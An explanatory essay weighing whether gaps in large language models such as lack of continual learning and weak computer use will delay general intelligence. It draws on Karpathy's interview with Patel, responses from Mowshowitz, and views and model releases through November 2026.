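# Do cognitive deficits in large language models slow progress toward general intelligence? Expert views and evidence

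## How language models learn, remember and act

Large language models (LLMs) are computer systems that learn to predict how a piece of text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. By October 2026 AI systems could write software and prove abstract mathematical conjectures, according to *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, Mint's profile of the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. Yet a year earlier Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, had said of LLMs that "you're not going to hire this thing as an intern". He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, and he thought the missing abilities would take about ten years to build. Hassabis also sees abilities missing, but in October 2026 he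 expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, within two to three years. Experts disagree about how much these gaps should delay AGI, and the question is hard to judge without knowing how LLMs learn, remember and act.

### Training and fixed weights

Suppose a firm uses an LLM assistant to write its sales reports. The firm's financial year begins in April, so February falls in the fourth quarter. On Monday the assistant puts February in the first quarter, a manager corrects it, and the assistant fixes the report. On Tuesday the manager opens a new session and asks for another report, and the assistant again puts February in the first quarter.

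An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them step by step until the network produces useful output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that learning, in the strict sense, is this updating of weights.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The network receives text from the internet and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely next time. Karpathy argues that pretraining produces two separate things, a store of knowledge and a set of internal procedures for working through problems. The assistant's mistake presumably comes from the store of knowledge. In most writing "the first quarter" means January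 to March, so a model trained on that writing will tend to use that meaning.

Karpathy calls what the weights retain a "hazy recollection" of the training text. Patel gave rough figures for Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights has about 0.07 bits of storage for each token it read in training. When the same model has a text in front of it, its working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than facts retained, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but the direction matches what users find. Karpathy said that an LLM gets things roughly right when it answers questions about a book from its weights alone, and does much better once someone pastes in the chapter.

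After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted toward the attempts that score well. Karpathy gives the example of a maths problem with a known answer. The model makes, say, a hundred attempts, and three reach the answer. The procedure then makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any mistaken steps. Developers also shape the model's behaviour by running reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its replies. All this training may have made the sales assistant good at spreadsheets and careful with sums, but it could not have taught the assistant one firm's calendar, which the training never included.

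Then the developers freeze the weights and release the model. Neither a user's praise for an answer in a chat nor the manager's correction on Monday changes the weights. According to Transformer, this protects the product, because malicious users could otherwise train the model to be racist, and even well-meaning ones would probably make it lose earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers do train models further, but in large batches that they release as new versions. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so information about events between June and the release has to reach the model as text.

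Researchers have begun to test exceptions to fixed weights. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint, posted on 16 November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, in which an open model edited its own weights. The researchers gave a model of 27 billion weights access to those weights, a pool of graded maths problems and a Python workspace with the usual training tools switched off. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. This is still far from an assistant that retains a user's corrections from one day to the next, but it means that fixed weights reflect how companies run their products today, not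 a limit on what a network can do.

### The context window, agents and harnesses

The correction worked on Monday because it was in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. Karpathy compares the window to a person's working memory. Windows have become very large. Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens, or about a dozen novels, based on Transformer's estimate of 25 novels for two million tokens.

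In-context learning is a model's ability to adapt to material in its context window without any change to its weights. OpenAI first demonstrated it in 2020 with GPT-3. For example, a network trained on such puzzles can take pairs of numbers that all lie on one straight line, work out the line, and supply the second number of a new pair when given the first. Karpathy recalled research that looked inside a network doing this and found that its layers carried out something like the error-correcting steps of training. He added that nobody knows how in-context learning works in general. Patel said that models seem most intelligent to him in this setting, when they notice a mistake, back up and try another way.

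The new session on Tuesday began with an empty context window, so the assistant had only what was already in its weights. Karpathy suggests that when people sleep, the brain distils some of the day's events into its connections, and he sees no equivalent in LLMs.

Software around the model can help with this problem. An LLM on its own only takes in and produces text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores notes and manages its context window. The harness puts the task and some instructions into the window. The model then writes a request, for instance to open the sales spreadsheet. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the window, the model writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until the report is done. An agent is a model that works through many steps this way, with tools such as a browser or a code editor. One example is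 OpenAI's Codex, which writes and edits software and which Karpathy said he used daily.

The same harness can also give the model a kind of memory. If the harness saves a note on Monday that the financial year starts in April, and loads it into the model's context window on Tuesday, Tuesday's report will be correct. Claude appears to remember its users in the same way, with the information stored in a separate database. Transformer compares it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

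So a statement such as "the assistant cannot remember" may be true of the model but false of the product. The note also helps only if the correction is identified on Monday as worth saving, the harness loads the note at the right moment, and the model applies it to a report that may look rather different. One rule about April is an easy case because it can be written down. An employee who spends a year in the sales department also learns a lot that nobody writes down, and experts disagree about whether notes and longer windows can replace that kind of learning.

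The word "agent" has caused confusion. Karpathy means something close to "an employee or an intern that you would hire". Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, wrote in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he preferred a different definition. A day before Willison wrote this, he had accepted 2025 as the year of agents, whereas Karpathy spoke of a decade of agents.

### Four meanings of AGI

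Definitions of AGI vary at least as much, and forecasts vary with them.

Karpathy's practical test for agents is whether an employer would give the work to the system instead of to a person. For AGI, he keeps the definition he remembers from OpenAI's early days, a system that can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. People now routinely drop physical work from that definition, which he calls a major concession because he guesses that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work that someone could do from home. The forgetful sales assistant fails by either standard, since few employers would keep an intern who had to be told the same information every morning.

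Hassabis told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, in January 2026 that AGI means a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The interviewer had just told him that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted everyone to agree that AGI had already been passed. Hassabis rejected this and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. Under his definition, a system that lacks even one human cognitive ability is not AGI, however much money it earns.

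Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a more modest standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They test for ten broad abilities taken from the psychology of human intelligence. The memory skills include "personalization adherence", the ability to retain a rule, preference or correction and apply it later without a reminder, which the sales assistant lacks on Tuesday. They leave out physical skills and specialised know-how, and they warn that their measure does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore qualify as AGI and still be poor at tax law, or do a great deal of profitable work without qualifying.

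The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, has used a much higher bar for AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human meets this bar, since nobody is among the best tenth of lawyers, actuaries and translators at once. A forecaster could therefore expect a hireable digital intern in 2028 and AGI by the institute's definition decades later without contradiction.

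Whether AGI has arrived can depend on the definition alone, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and said that it marked the start of the "AGI era", as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, George Musser reported several researchers' responses to the claim in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes AGI arrived years ago, because the early LLMs could handle an open-ended range of tasks even though developers had trained them only to predict the next word. In his view, that range is what "general" means, and skill is a separate matter, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, who championed AGI long before the big companies did, thinks it has yet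 to arrive. When he used Astra, he found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree about every line of Astra's output and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas thinks it has because he requires only breadth, while Goertzel thinks it is still to come because he also requires invention. No benchmark result can settle this disagreement because it is about what counts as AGI.

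Karpathy and Hassabis both set a high standard for AGI, and both say AI still lacks lasting learning from experience, among other things. Hassabis named this gap in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The two disagree about how quickly researchers will close it. This disagreement is more tractable because evidence can change people's minds about it, and it seems to have changed Hassabis's. In December 2025, he still thought AGI could be five to ten years away.

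### The frontier in November 2026

When Karpathy gave his interview in October 2025, the best model available to him was OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Thirteen months later, the three largest US developers released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's chronology: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

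Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, passing Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Most other figures come from the companies. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. Karpathy had earlier listed computer use among the things agents could not do. According to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than September's GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

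OpenAI also rated the new Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of further AI. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the company's first public model with that rating. If the rating is accurate, models that still lack some human abilities may already be helping researchers develop those abilities faster.

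## Karpathy's view: missing abilities and a decade of work

When Karpathy spoke with Patel in October 2025, people in the industry were calling 2025 the year of agents. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) credits the phrase to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. Karpathy thought the phrase was an over-prediction and answered with "the decade of agents". He called early agents such as Claude and Codex extremely impressive, but he doubted that such programs were about to do the work of employees.

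### The abilities he found missing

When Patel asked what would take ten years, Karpathy said that agents were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer as an office worker does, and were not multimodal enough, meaning that they were weaker with images, sound and video than with text. They also lacked continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge from experience: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." The sales assistant that puts February in the wrong quarter every morning lacks this ability.

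When Patel later asked which part of human intelligence the models had most failed to reproduce, Karpathy compared them with parts of the brain. He likened the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, to the cortex, because both can learn patterns from almost any kind of input. The reasoning that newer models write out before answering reminded him of the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning. He thought reinforcement learning did a little of what the basal ganglia do. But he could find no obvious counterpart to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, or to the amygdala and other old structures behind emotion and instinct. He was willing to leave out the cerebellum, which may not matter for thought.

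He called these analogies imperfect and doubted that anyone should try to build a copy of the brain. He said he prefers to think of LLMs as "ghosts" because developers train them to imitate what people have written, whereas evolution produced animals. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a point-by-point reply to the interview, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the anatomical comparisons because he wanted to know which abilities were missing. His objection seems right, since saying that a model has no hippocampus adds little to saying that it has no lasting memory, and doesn't help a forecaster judge how hard the gap is to close.

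Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also ranked the deficits differently. He thought that agents outside coding were limited less by a lack of intelligence than by a lack of context and trouble with particular tasks, such as the details of computer use. He thought much of this could be solved quickly if someone put in the work. He was not convinced that continual learning was a distinct ability. In theory, a user can put everything into the context window, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued. Mowshowitz thought the important difference between people and models was sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets out of each example.

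Karpathy thought the memory problem was harder than it looks because people do not learn from a book just by taking in the words. He said they also use it to prompt their own thinking or discuss it with friends at a book club. An LLM could write reflections on each chapter and then train on them, but the reflections would be too similar. Any one would look fine, but ten would be nearly identical, just as ChatGPT, by his count, tells only about three jokes. Training on too much of its own output makes a model worse, because that output covers such a small part of what someone could think about the chapter.

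He called this a research problem but wavered on how hard it is to solve. He first said there was possibly no fundamental solution, then said a few minutes later that developers could probably push a model toward more varied answers, though it might drift into strange language. He had not run the experiments. Mowshowitz thought the problem looked like a "skill issue" and said there were many fixes he would want to try, but his view is also a hunch.

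### What happened when he built nanochat

Karpathy's best evidence came from his own programming. A day or two before the interview, he had released nanochat, a small but complete program for building a chatbot like ChatGPT. It has about 8,000 lines and took him a little over a month. He had tried using coding agents, but reported on X that they were "net unhelpful". Patel asked him what had gone wrong.

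His main example concerned coordinating the chips that train nanochat's network. Nanochat uses eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Each GPU processes its own share of the text and calculates a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the network's errors. The GPUs then have to combine their gradients, or they would end up training eight different networks. PyTorch, a software library common in AI research, has a standard container for this called Distributed Data Parallel. The programmer puts the network inside the container, and the GPUs exchange gradients automatically. Karpathy did not need the container. He instead wrote his own routine, which exchanges the gradients inside the optimizer, the part of the program that updates the weights.

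The agents kept trying to bring the container back. Karpathy thought they had absorbed so much ordinary code from the internet that they treated his as ordinary too. They also added try-catch statements, which tell a program what to do if something fails. A company with millions of users might want that protection, but nanochat rests on assumptions that Karpathy knew to be safe, so the extra lines only made it longer and harder to read. Several times the agents used deprecated interfaces, which are old ways of calling a library that its developers have told people to stop using. He could have cleaned all this up, but then the agents would not have saved him any work.

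Models did help with other parts of the project. Karpathy mostly used autocomplete. He typed a few letters where the new code belonged and the model supplied the rest, which he found quicker than describing what he wanted in English. He let an agent write some of the code for nanochat's report, a routine piece where mistakes would do little harm. He also relied on agents when he rewrote the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in Rust, a language fairly new to him. He felt safe doing so because he fully understood his Python version and had tests to check the new one against it.

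Patel found it odd that a model would get the techniques in nanochat wrong after reading about them. The techniques were not secret, and most were presumably in a published paper or even in public code. Karpathy replied that the models "know, but they don't fully know," because they could not fit a known technique into a program with its own style and assumptions.

This makes the deficit narrower than an inability to do anything new. The agents could read the custom routine in the code, but they still followed the habit from training. Mowshowitz had noticed the same thing when using LLMs, which repeatedly made the same mistake or proposed the same change. He thought the initial guess was reasonable, since almost nobody writes their own version of that container. The problem was that the model kept making the guess even after being told about the exception.

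Patel connected this to forecasts. Many of the shortest timelines assume that AI will take over AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. He mentioned *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on this idea, and asked listeners to picture a million copies of Karpathy looking in parallel for small improvements to a network's design. If agents can build a standard web application but struggle with research code, their success with web applications makes that future look closer than it is. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer". He said the models were not very good at code that nobody had written before, which is the kind needed to develop a new model.

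Mowshowitz accepted that Karpathy's experience with one project was relevant evidence for longer timelines, and that people risked overrating the progress of coding agents. But he suspected that Karpathy held code to an unusually high standard and worked on problems unusually ill-suited to LLMs. A model that cannot write research code may still speed up research by answering questions and helping to find bugs, although Mowshowitz did not think this would set off a runaway loop. Karpathy already used GPT-5 Pro this way. When he had 20 minutes to wait, he pasted in the entire program and asked about it, and the answers were often surprisingly good by the standards of a year earlier.

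### The cognitive core

Karpathy traced the trouble with nanochat to too much memory. He thinks the knowledge a model picks up in pretraining is probably holding it back, because the model relies on that knowledge too much and does badly on anything far from what exists on the internet. He would like researchers to remove most of this knowledge and keep the "cognitive core", his term for the procedures for solving problems. Such a model could plan and would have the concept of an experiment. If asked for an obscure fact, it would recognise that it lacked the fact and look it up.

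He supported this by comparing LLMs with people. An LLM trained on a random string of characters can recite the whole string after one or two passes, which no person could do. Karpathy considers this human weakness an advantage, because someone who cannot memorise everything has to look for the general pattern.

On Karpathy's account, an LLM remembers too much of the internet but forgets the manager's correction by the next day. These two faults may need different remedies. Saved notes can restore the correction, but a note that nanochat does not use the standard container would be less certain to help, because the agents working on it could already see this in the code.

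Karpathy guessed that a cognitive core might need only about a billion weights, when the leading models of 2025 had about a trillion. He blamed their size on their training text. He said that a random document from a pretraining set is usually rubbish, full of things like stock tickers, and that the network uses most of its capacity to memorise it. Better models could help select better text, and a small model could learn from a large one. Patel thought that even a billion weights might be too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an open model with 20 billion weights, was already far better than the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion, and asked why the shrinking would stop there. Karpathy replied that a model needs some knowledge of its own, since it cannot think properly if it has to look everything up.

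Mowshowitz took that last point much further and predicted that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He imagined a version of himself that was just as smart in the abstract but knew far less, and concluded that this person would in effect be rather dumb, citing young people as evidence. He argued that knowledge and varied context are part of thinking, and that if they get in a model's way, its developers have done something badly.

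One of his readers suggested that knowledge could still do harm during reinforcement learning, which rewards any method that reaches the right answer. A model that has seen the answer before can most easily earn the reward by recalling it, whereas a model that hasn't would have to learn to reason. If so, Mowshowitz could be right that knowledge helps a trained model think, and Karpathy could also be right that it interferes with the training. Researchers could test this by keeping certain answers out of one model's pretraining text, including them in another's, and comparing how well the two reason about new problems after the same reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Karpathy described the cognitive core as part of future research.

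### Why a decade

Patel said he could see what was missing as well as anyone but had no idea how to put a date on it, and he asked why it would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy answered that his estimate was partly intuition. He had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions about AI and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed tractable but difficult to him, and he said, "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." He did not estimate separately how long memory or computer use would take.

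Much of the experience behind Karpathy's intuition is of people trying to build agents too soon. From about 2013, researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents on Atari games. OpenAI also took up game playing, which Karpathy now regards as a misstep. He wanted an agent that did work more like an accountant's, so at OpenAI he worked on one that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. That failed too. The agent mashed keys and clicked around, but it earned rewards so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. It lacked the grasp of language and the world that a network gets from pretraining, which is why developers now build computer-using agents on top of LLMs. Karpathy later led the self-driving work at Tesla, which he calls a "march of nines" because of the effort each further digit of reliability takes.

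He also concluded from an earlier experiment that AI progress comes from many sources at once, none of them dominant, and that the next ten years would change the field about as much as the last ten had. A few years before, he had rebuilt a 1989 neural network that Yann LeCun had trained to read handwritten digits, and tried to improve it with everything the field had learned since. Thirty-three years of better algorithms halved its errors, but reducing them further took ten times as much training data and much more computation.

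Mowshowitz wondered whether this was the main point of disagreement. He thought it "rather crazy" to expect the years from 2025 to 2035 to resemble those from 2015 to 2025, because investment had become enormous and AI was already speeding up AI research. A decade seemed to him "an eternity" for useful agents. He also argued that everything doesn't have to improve together, because developers can often make up for a weakness in one area by putting more resources into another.

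His first objection depends on whether agents can write the code that AI research needs, which was also the issue with nanochat. If they cannot, they can speed up that research only so much, and a steady pace is more plausible. If they can, a forecast extrapolated from the past 15 years leaves out a source of speedup that did not exist in those years.

It is also not obvious whether Karpathy was forecasting AGI or agents. According to the episode's title, AGI is a decade away, but Patel's opening question and Karpathy's answer were about agents. In his follow-up on X, as quoted by Roytburg, Karpathy did refer to AGI, writing that ten years "should otherwise be a very bullish timeline for AGI". In another line from the follow-up, quoted by Mowshowitz, he called his timelines "5-10X pessimistic" by the standards of an AI house party in San Francisco, but still quite optimistic compared with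 those of the growing number of AI sceptics.

So Karpathy was willing to apply the ten-year estimate to AGI, though he did not say whether agents that work like employees would come sooner. He may not have seen much difference between the two. If we set aside physical work, AGI by his definition is close to an agent that an employer could hire for any desk job. Mowshowitz also suspected that Karpathy's idea of a working agent was essentially AGI.

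Karpathy's ten-year estimate sounded gloomy mainly because other prominent forecasts were shorter. Sam Altman was predicting AI that surpassed any human in any specialty by 2030, Roytburg noted, and Amodei expected systems better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Elon Musk had said AGI would come that year or the next. One startup founder wrote that if the interview did not pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "one decade away" had become the anti-hype position, since he was not sure ten years would be enough time to prepare. Karpathy told Patel that he was reacting to very fast timelines, which he had heard reputable people get wrong throughout his career. He said he wanted forecasts to be well calibrated because some of them have geopolitical consequences.

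Karpathy expected AI to take over work gradually, along what he called an "autonomy slider". In a call centre, AI might take 80% of the calls and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise a team of five AIs. He thought programming was the perfect first job for agents because code is text and programmers already had tools that show what an agent has changed. Nobody had built similar tools for slides. He also expected the economy to keep growing at about 2% a year, which Mowshowitz could not reconcile with machines that do any economically valuable task.

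### What changed after October 2025

Karpathy changed his judgment of coding agents within about two months. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports this from his January 2026 post, in which he called it the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. He wrote that the agents, Claude and Codex in particular, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". On 26 December he had already written that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", in a post that Alberto (2026) quotes in full in *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*.

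In February he went further, saying that agents had barely worked before December but had worked since. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he credited better models and their ability to stay on a task for longer. His example was a dashboard for analysing video. He described it in plain English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, dealt with the problems it ran into, and finished the program. He said this would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. In March he told the *No Priors* podcast that he hardly wrote code by hand any more, according to 夕小瑶科技说's Chinese retrospective *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

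Some headlines made Karpathy's reversal look bigger than it was. According to The Decoder's headline, he had called agents useless in October, but he was using them daily at the time. His remark that "they just don't work" was about using them in place of an employee. Still, he had gone from typing most of his code with autocomplete to having agents write most of it, and he had not expected that in 2025.

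He still saw many faults. In January he wrote that agents no longer made simple syntax errors but now made "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". They would make a wrong assumption and build on it without checking. They did not ask for clarification when the task was unclear, point out inconsistencies, or push back when the user was wrong. They also made programs too complicated, such as by writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and then shortened them as soon as he complained. He had seen the same bloat with nanochat. He advised people to "watch them like a hawk" when working on code that mattered.

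This counts against one step in the reasoning behind Karpathy's October forecast. He had said that agents failed because they lacked several abilities, including continual learning. Two months later, agents were doing most of his coding, though they still lacked continual learning. Hassabis was still describing it as missing in April 2026. At least in programming, then, an agent could become very useful without it.

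But Karpathy had expected agents to succeed first in programming, so his change of mind is weaker evidence about accountants or call centres. In February he still thought that agents needed a person to supply direction, judgement, taste and oversight, which sounds more like a move along his autonomy slider than like an intern he would hire. The dashboard does not retest his complaint about nanochat either, because many people have written dashboards and he had said in October that agents were good at code with many examples online. The podcaster Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence that AI was accelerating, including Karpathy's change of mind, and found it less decisive than it first appears. He pointed out that models still struggled with complex, real-world tasks.

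On 19 May 2026, Karpathy joined the pretraining team at Anthropic. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team, said Karpathy would build a group to use Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Buntz (2026), in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*. Seven months earlier, Karpathy had doubted that models could write the code for this kind of research, and that doubt was a reason for his longer timelines. He said he was joining because the next few years at the frontier of LLMs would be "especially formative", as Geo News' *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* reported. His decision suggests that he now thought the project worth his time, but it doesn't show how much Claude speeds up the research.

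The job also gave him a stake in a company that sells agents, though it is unclear for how long. In July he removed Anthropic from his profile on X, and rumours spread that he had resigned. Neither he nor the company had commented when henry (2026) reported the rumours in *卡帕西删除Anthropic简介，入职68天疑似已离职*.

In October 2026, a year after the interview, Karpathy wrote that advanced AI could now do in weeks what had once taken some of the most experienced professionals years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* describes the post, in which he tried to explain why people disagree so much about AI. He roughly estimated that 6 billion people have barely used an LLM, another 1 to 2 billion use free chatbots for tasks like simple research and writing, 20 million use the best public models for professional work, and only 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the AI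 companies. He wrote that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a few are feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical".

If he is right, people who find AI disappointing and people who find it astonishing may both be describing their experience accurately. Outsiders would also find it hard to check his most dramatic claim, because so few people can use the systems it is about. Karpathy added that people were struggling to keep up with what thousands of agents produce, and that mathematicians might spend a while studying the 722 manuscripts of AI-written mathematics.

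His tone had changed a great deal since he told Patel that the models were "not there". But he does not seem to have given a new date for AGI or said whether he still stands by his estimate of a decade.

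## Patel, Hassabis and Sutskever: models do not learn on the job

Karpathy considered continual learning one of several missing abilities. Dwarkesh Patel had already called it the main one four months before he interviewed Karpathy. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that models would remain poor substitutes for employees until they could learn at work as people do. Demis Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also say models lack this ability, but the three men describe different faults.

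### A hundred hours of podcast work

Patel's evidence came from running his podcast, for which he had probably spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools for post-production. He wanted models to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post on Twitter, and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these tasks ought to suit a language model because they are short, self-contained, and have text as both input and output.

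Patel allowed that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks, but he complained that it stays at that level. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience responds to, and learning what excites him, without anyone having to design a training exercise for each part of their job. With a model, he could only keep rewording the instructions, which produced nothing close to the same improvement.

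He compared this to teaching the saxophone from written notes. A student tries the instrument once and makes a mistake. The teacher sends her away, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to the next student, who has never played either. No student will learn to play from the notes, however good they become.

Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions for the first four paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and told it so. After that it began to make good suggestions, but the next session started from nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, condenses a long session into a summary to get around this. Patel found that it often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected summaries to work even less well outside software, where people write down less of what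 they know.

Patel used this experience to dispute the claim that today's AI would transform the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped. He thought big companies were holding back because it was hard to get humanlike labour out of models, not because their managers were stodgy. He still paid a person to rewrite his transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it. He guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if progress stopped, whereas two Anthropic researchers had told him that most such work could be automated within five years even without further progress.

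Patel's podcast is a demanding test of learning on the job because the standard is his own taste, which he has never fully written down. A clerk who processes standard insurance claims may need much less of that kind of learning. The hundred hours are therefore stronger evidence about some white-collar jobs than others, and his estimate for the whole economy is a guess.

### 2028 for taxes, 2032 for learning at work

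Patel said he would take an even bet on two forecasts. The first was that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to chase receipts on different websites, find whatever was missing, email people for invoices, and send the form to the tax authority. The second was that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. For example, after six months an AI video editor would have to understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

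Patel based his 2028 forecast on an analogy with language models. He thought computer use was at the GPT-2 stage, and that an agent that could do taxes would be the equivalent of GPT-4. OpenAI took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four years from June 2025 is 2029, so the analogy only roughly supports his date. He doubted that progress would be faster because an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and because the internet doesn't have as much recorded computer use as it has text.

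Patel had even less evidence for his 2032 estimate. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. Like Karpathy's estimate of a decade, this is a judgment about how fast the field moves. Patel called his probability distributions "super wide" and considered superintelligence by 2028 plausible. He also thought the chance of AGI in any given year would fall after 2030, because companies could not keep increasing training compute more than fourfold each year.

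### What the companies' spending suggests

In December 2025, Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument that did not depend on his own tools. It runs as follows:

1. AI companies pay a whole chain of suppliers to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, which teach models particular skills such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
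2. A humanlike learner would not need them, because people pick up new software at work without rehearsing every program beforehand.
3. If such a learner were about to arrive, most of this practice would be pointless.
4. So either the companies are wasting their money or such a learner is not near, and their spending suggests that they expect models to go on struggling to learn at work.

One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again for every customer. Patel agreed about browsers and other common tools, but he thought people underrated how much of a job is specific to one workplace. At a dinner he attended, a biologist said that her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or merely looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook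 problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty, because it is not worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task, and the biologist's employer needs someone who can learn each task from a few remarks.

He had also heard that the practice environments are a step toward an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it would then work out how to make models learn. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He added that automating AI research does not require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides.

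The argument counts against anyone who is sure that a humanlike learner will arrive within months, but it is weaker evidence against a forecast of five years. A company that thinks the breakthrough could take two to ten years still has products to sell in the meantime, so buying practice environments makes sense for all but the shortest waits in that range.

### Why he is optimistic about the long term

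Patel described himself in December as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He is bearish because models do not learn on the job. If they could, copies of a model could pool what each of them learns in a way human workers cannot, so a model working in thousands of offices would in effect learn thousands of jobs at once. He had written in June that such a model might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, even if researchers made no further improvements to its algorithms.

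By December, Patel expected something more gradual. He pointed out that developers were still improving in-context learning five years after GPT-3. He thought continual learning would develop in the same way, with a first version probably in 2026 and human-level ability after another five to ten years. He expected rivals to copy any early advance. He also expected diminishing returns from pooling what AIs learn on the job, because the millionth AI consultant would learn far less that was new from its clients than the first thousand had.

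He expected AGI, which he defined as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, "in the next decade or two". He predicted that by 2030 the companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars, but that he would be pointing to some other missing ability. He had earlier expected general understanding and reasoning to be enough for AGI, and they were not. He therefore regards continual learning as the biggest obstacle he can see, but accepts that there may be others.

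### How his view moved in 2026

In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel said that models now did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips, but that he still hired people for such tasks because he could not help a model get better at them. Amodei replied that coding agents kept improving and that few of their users complained that the agents did not learn on the job. Patel suggested that programming was a special case because a program's code already records most of what a newcomer needs to know. He did not know how many other jobs have such a record.

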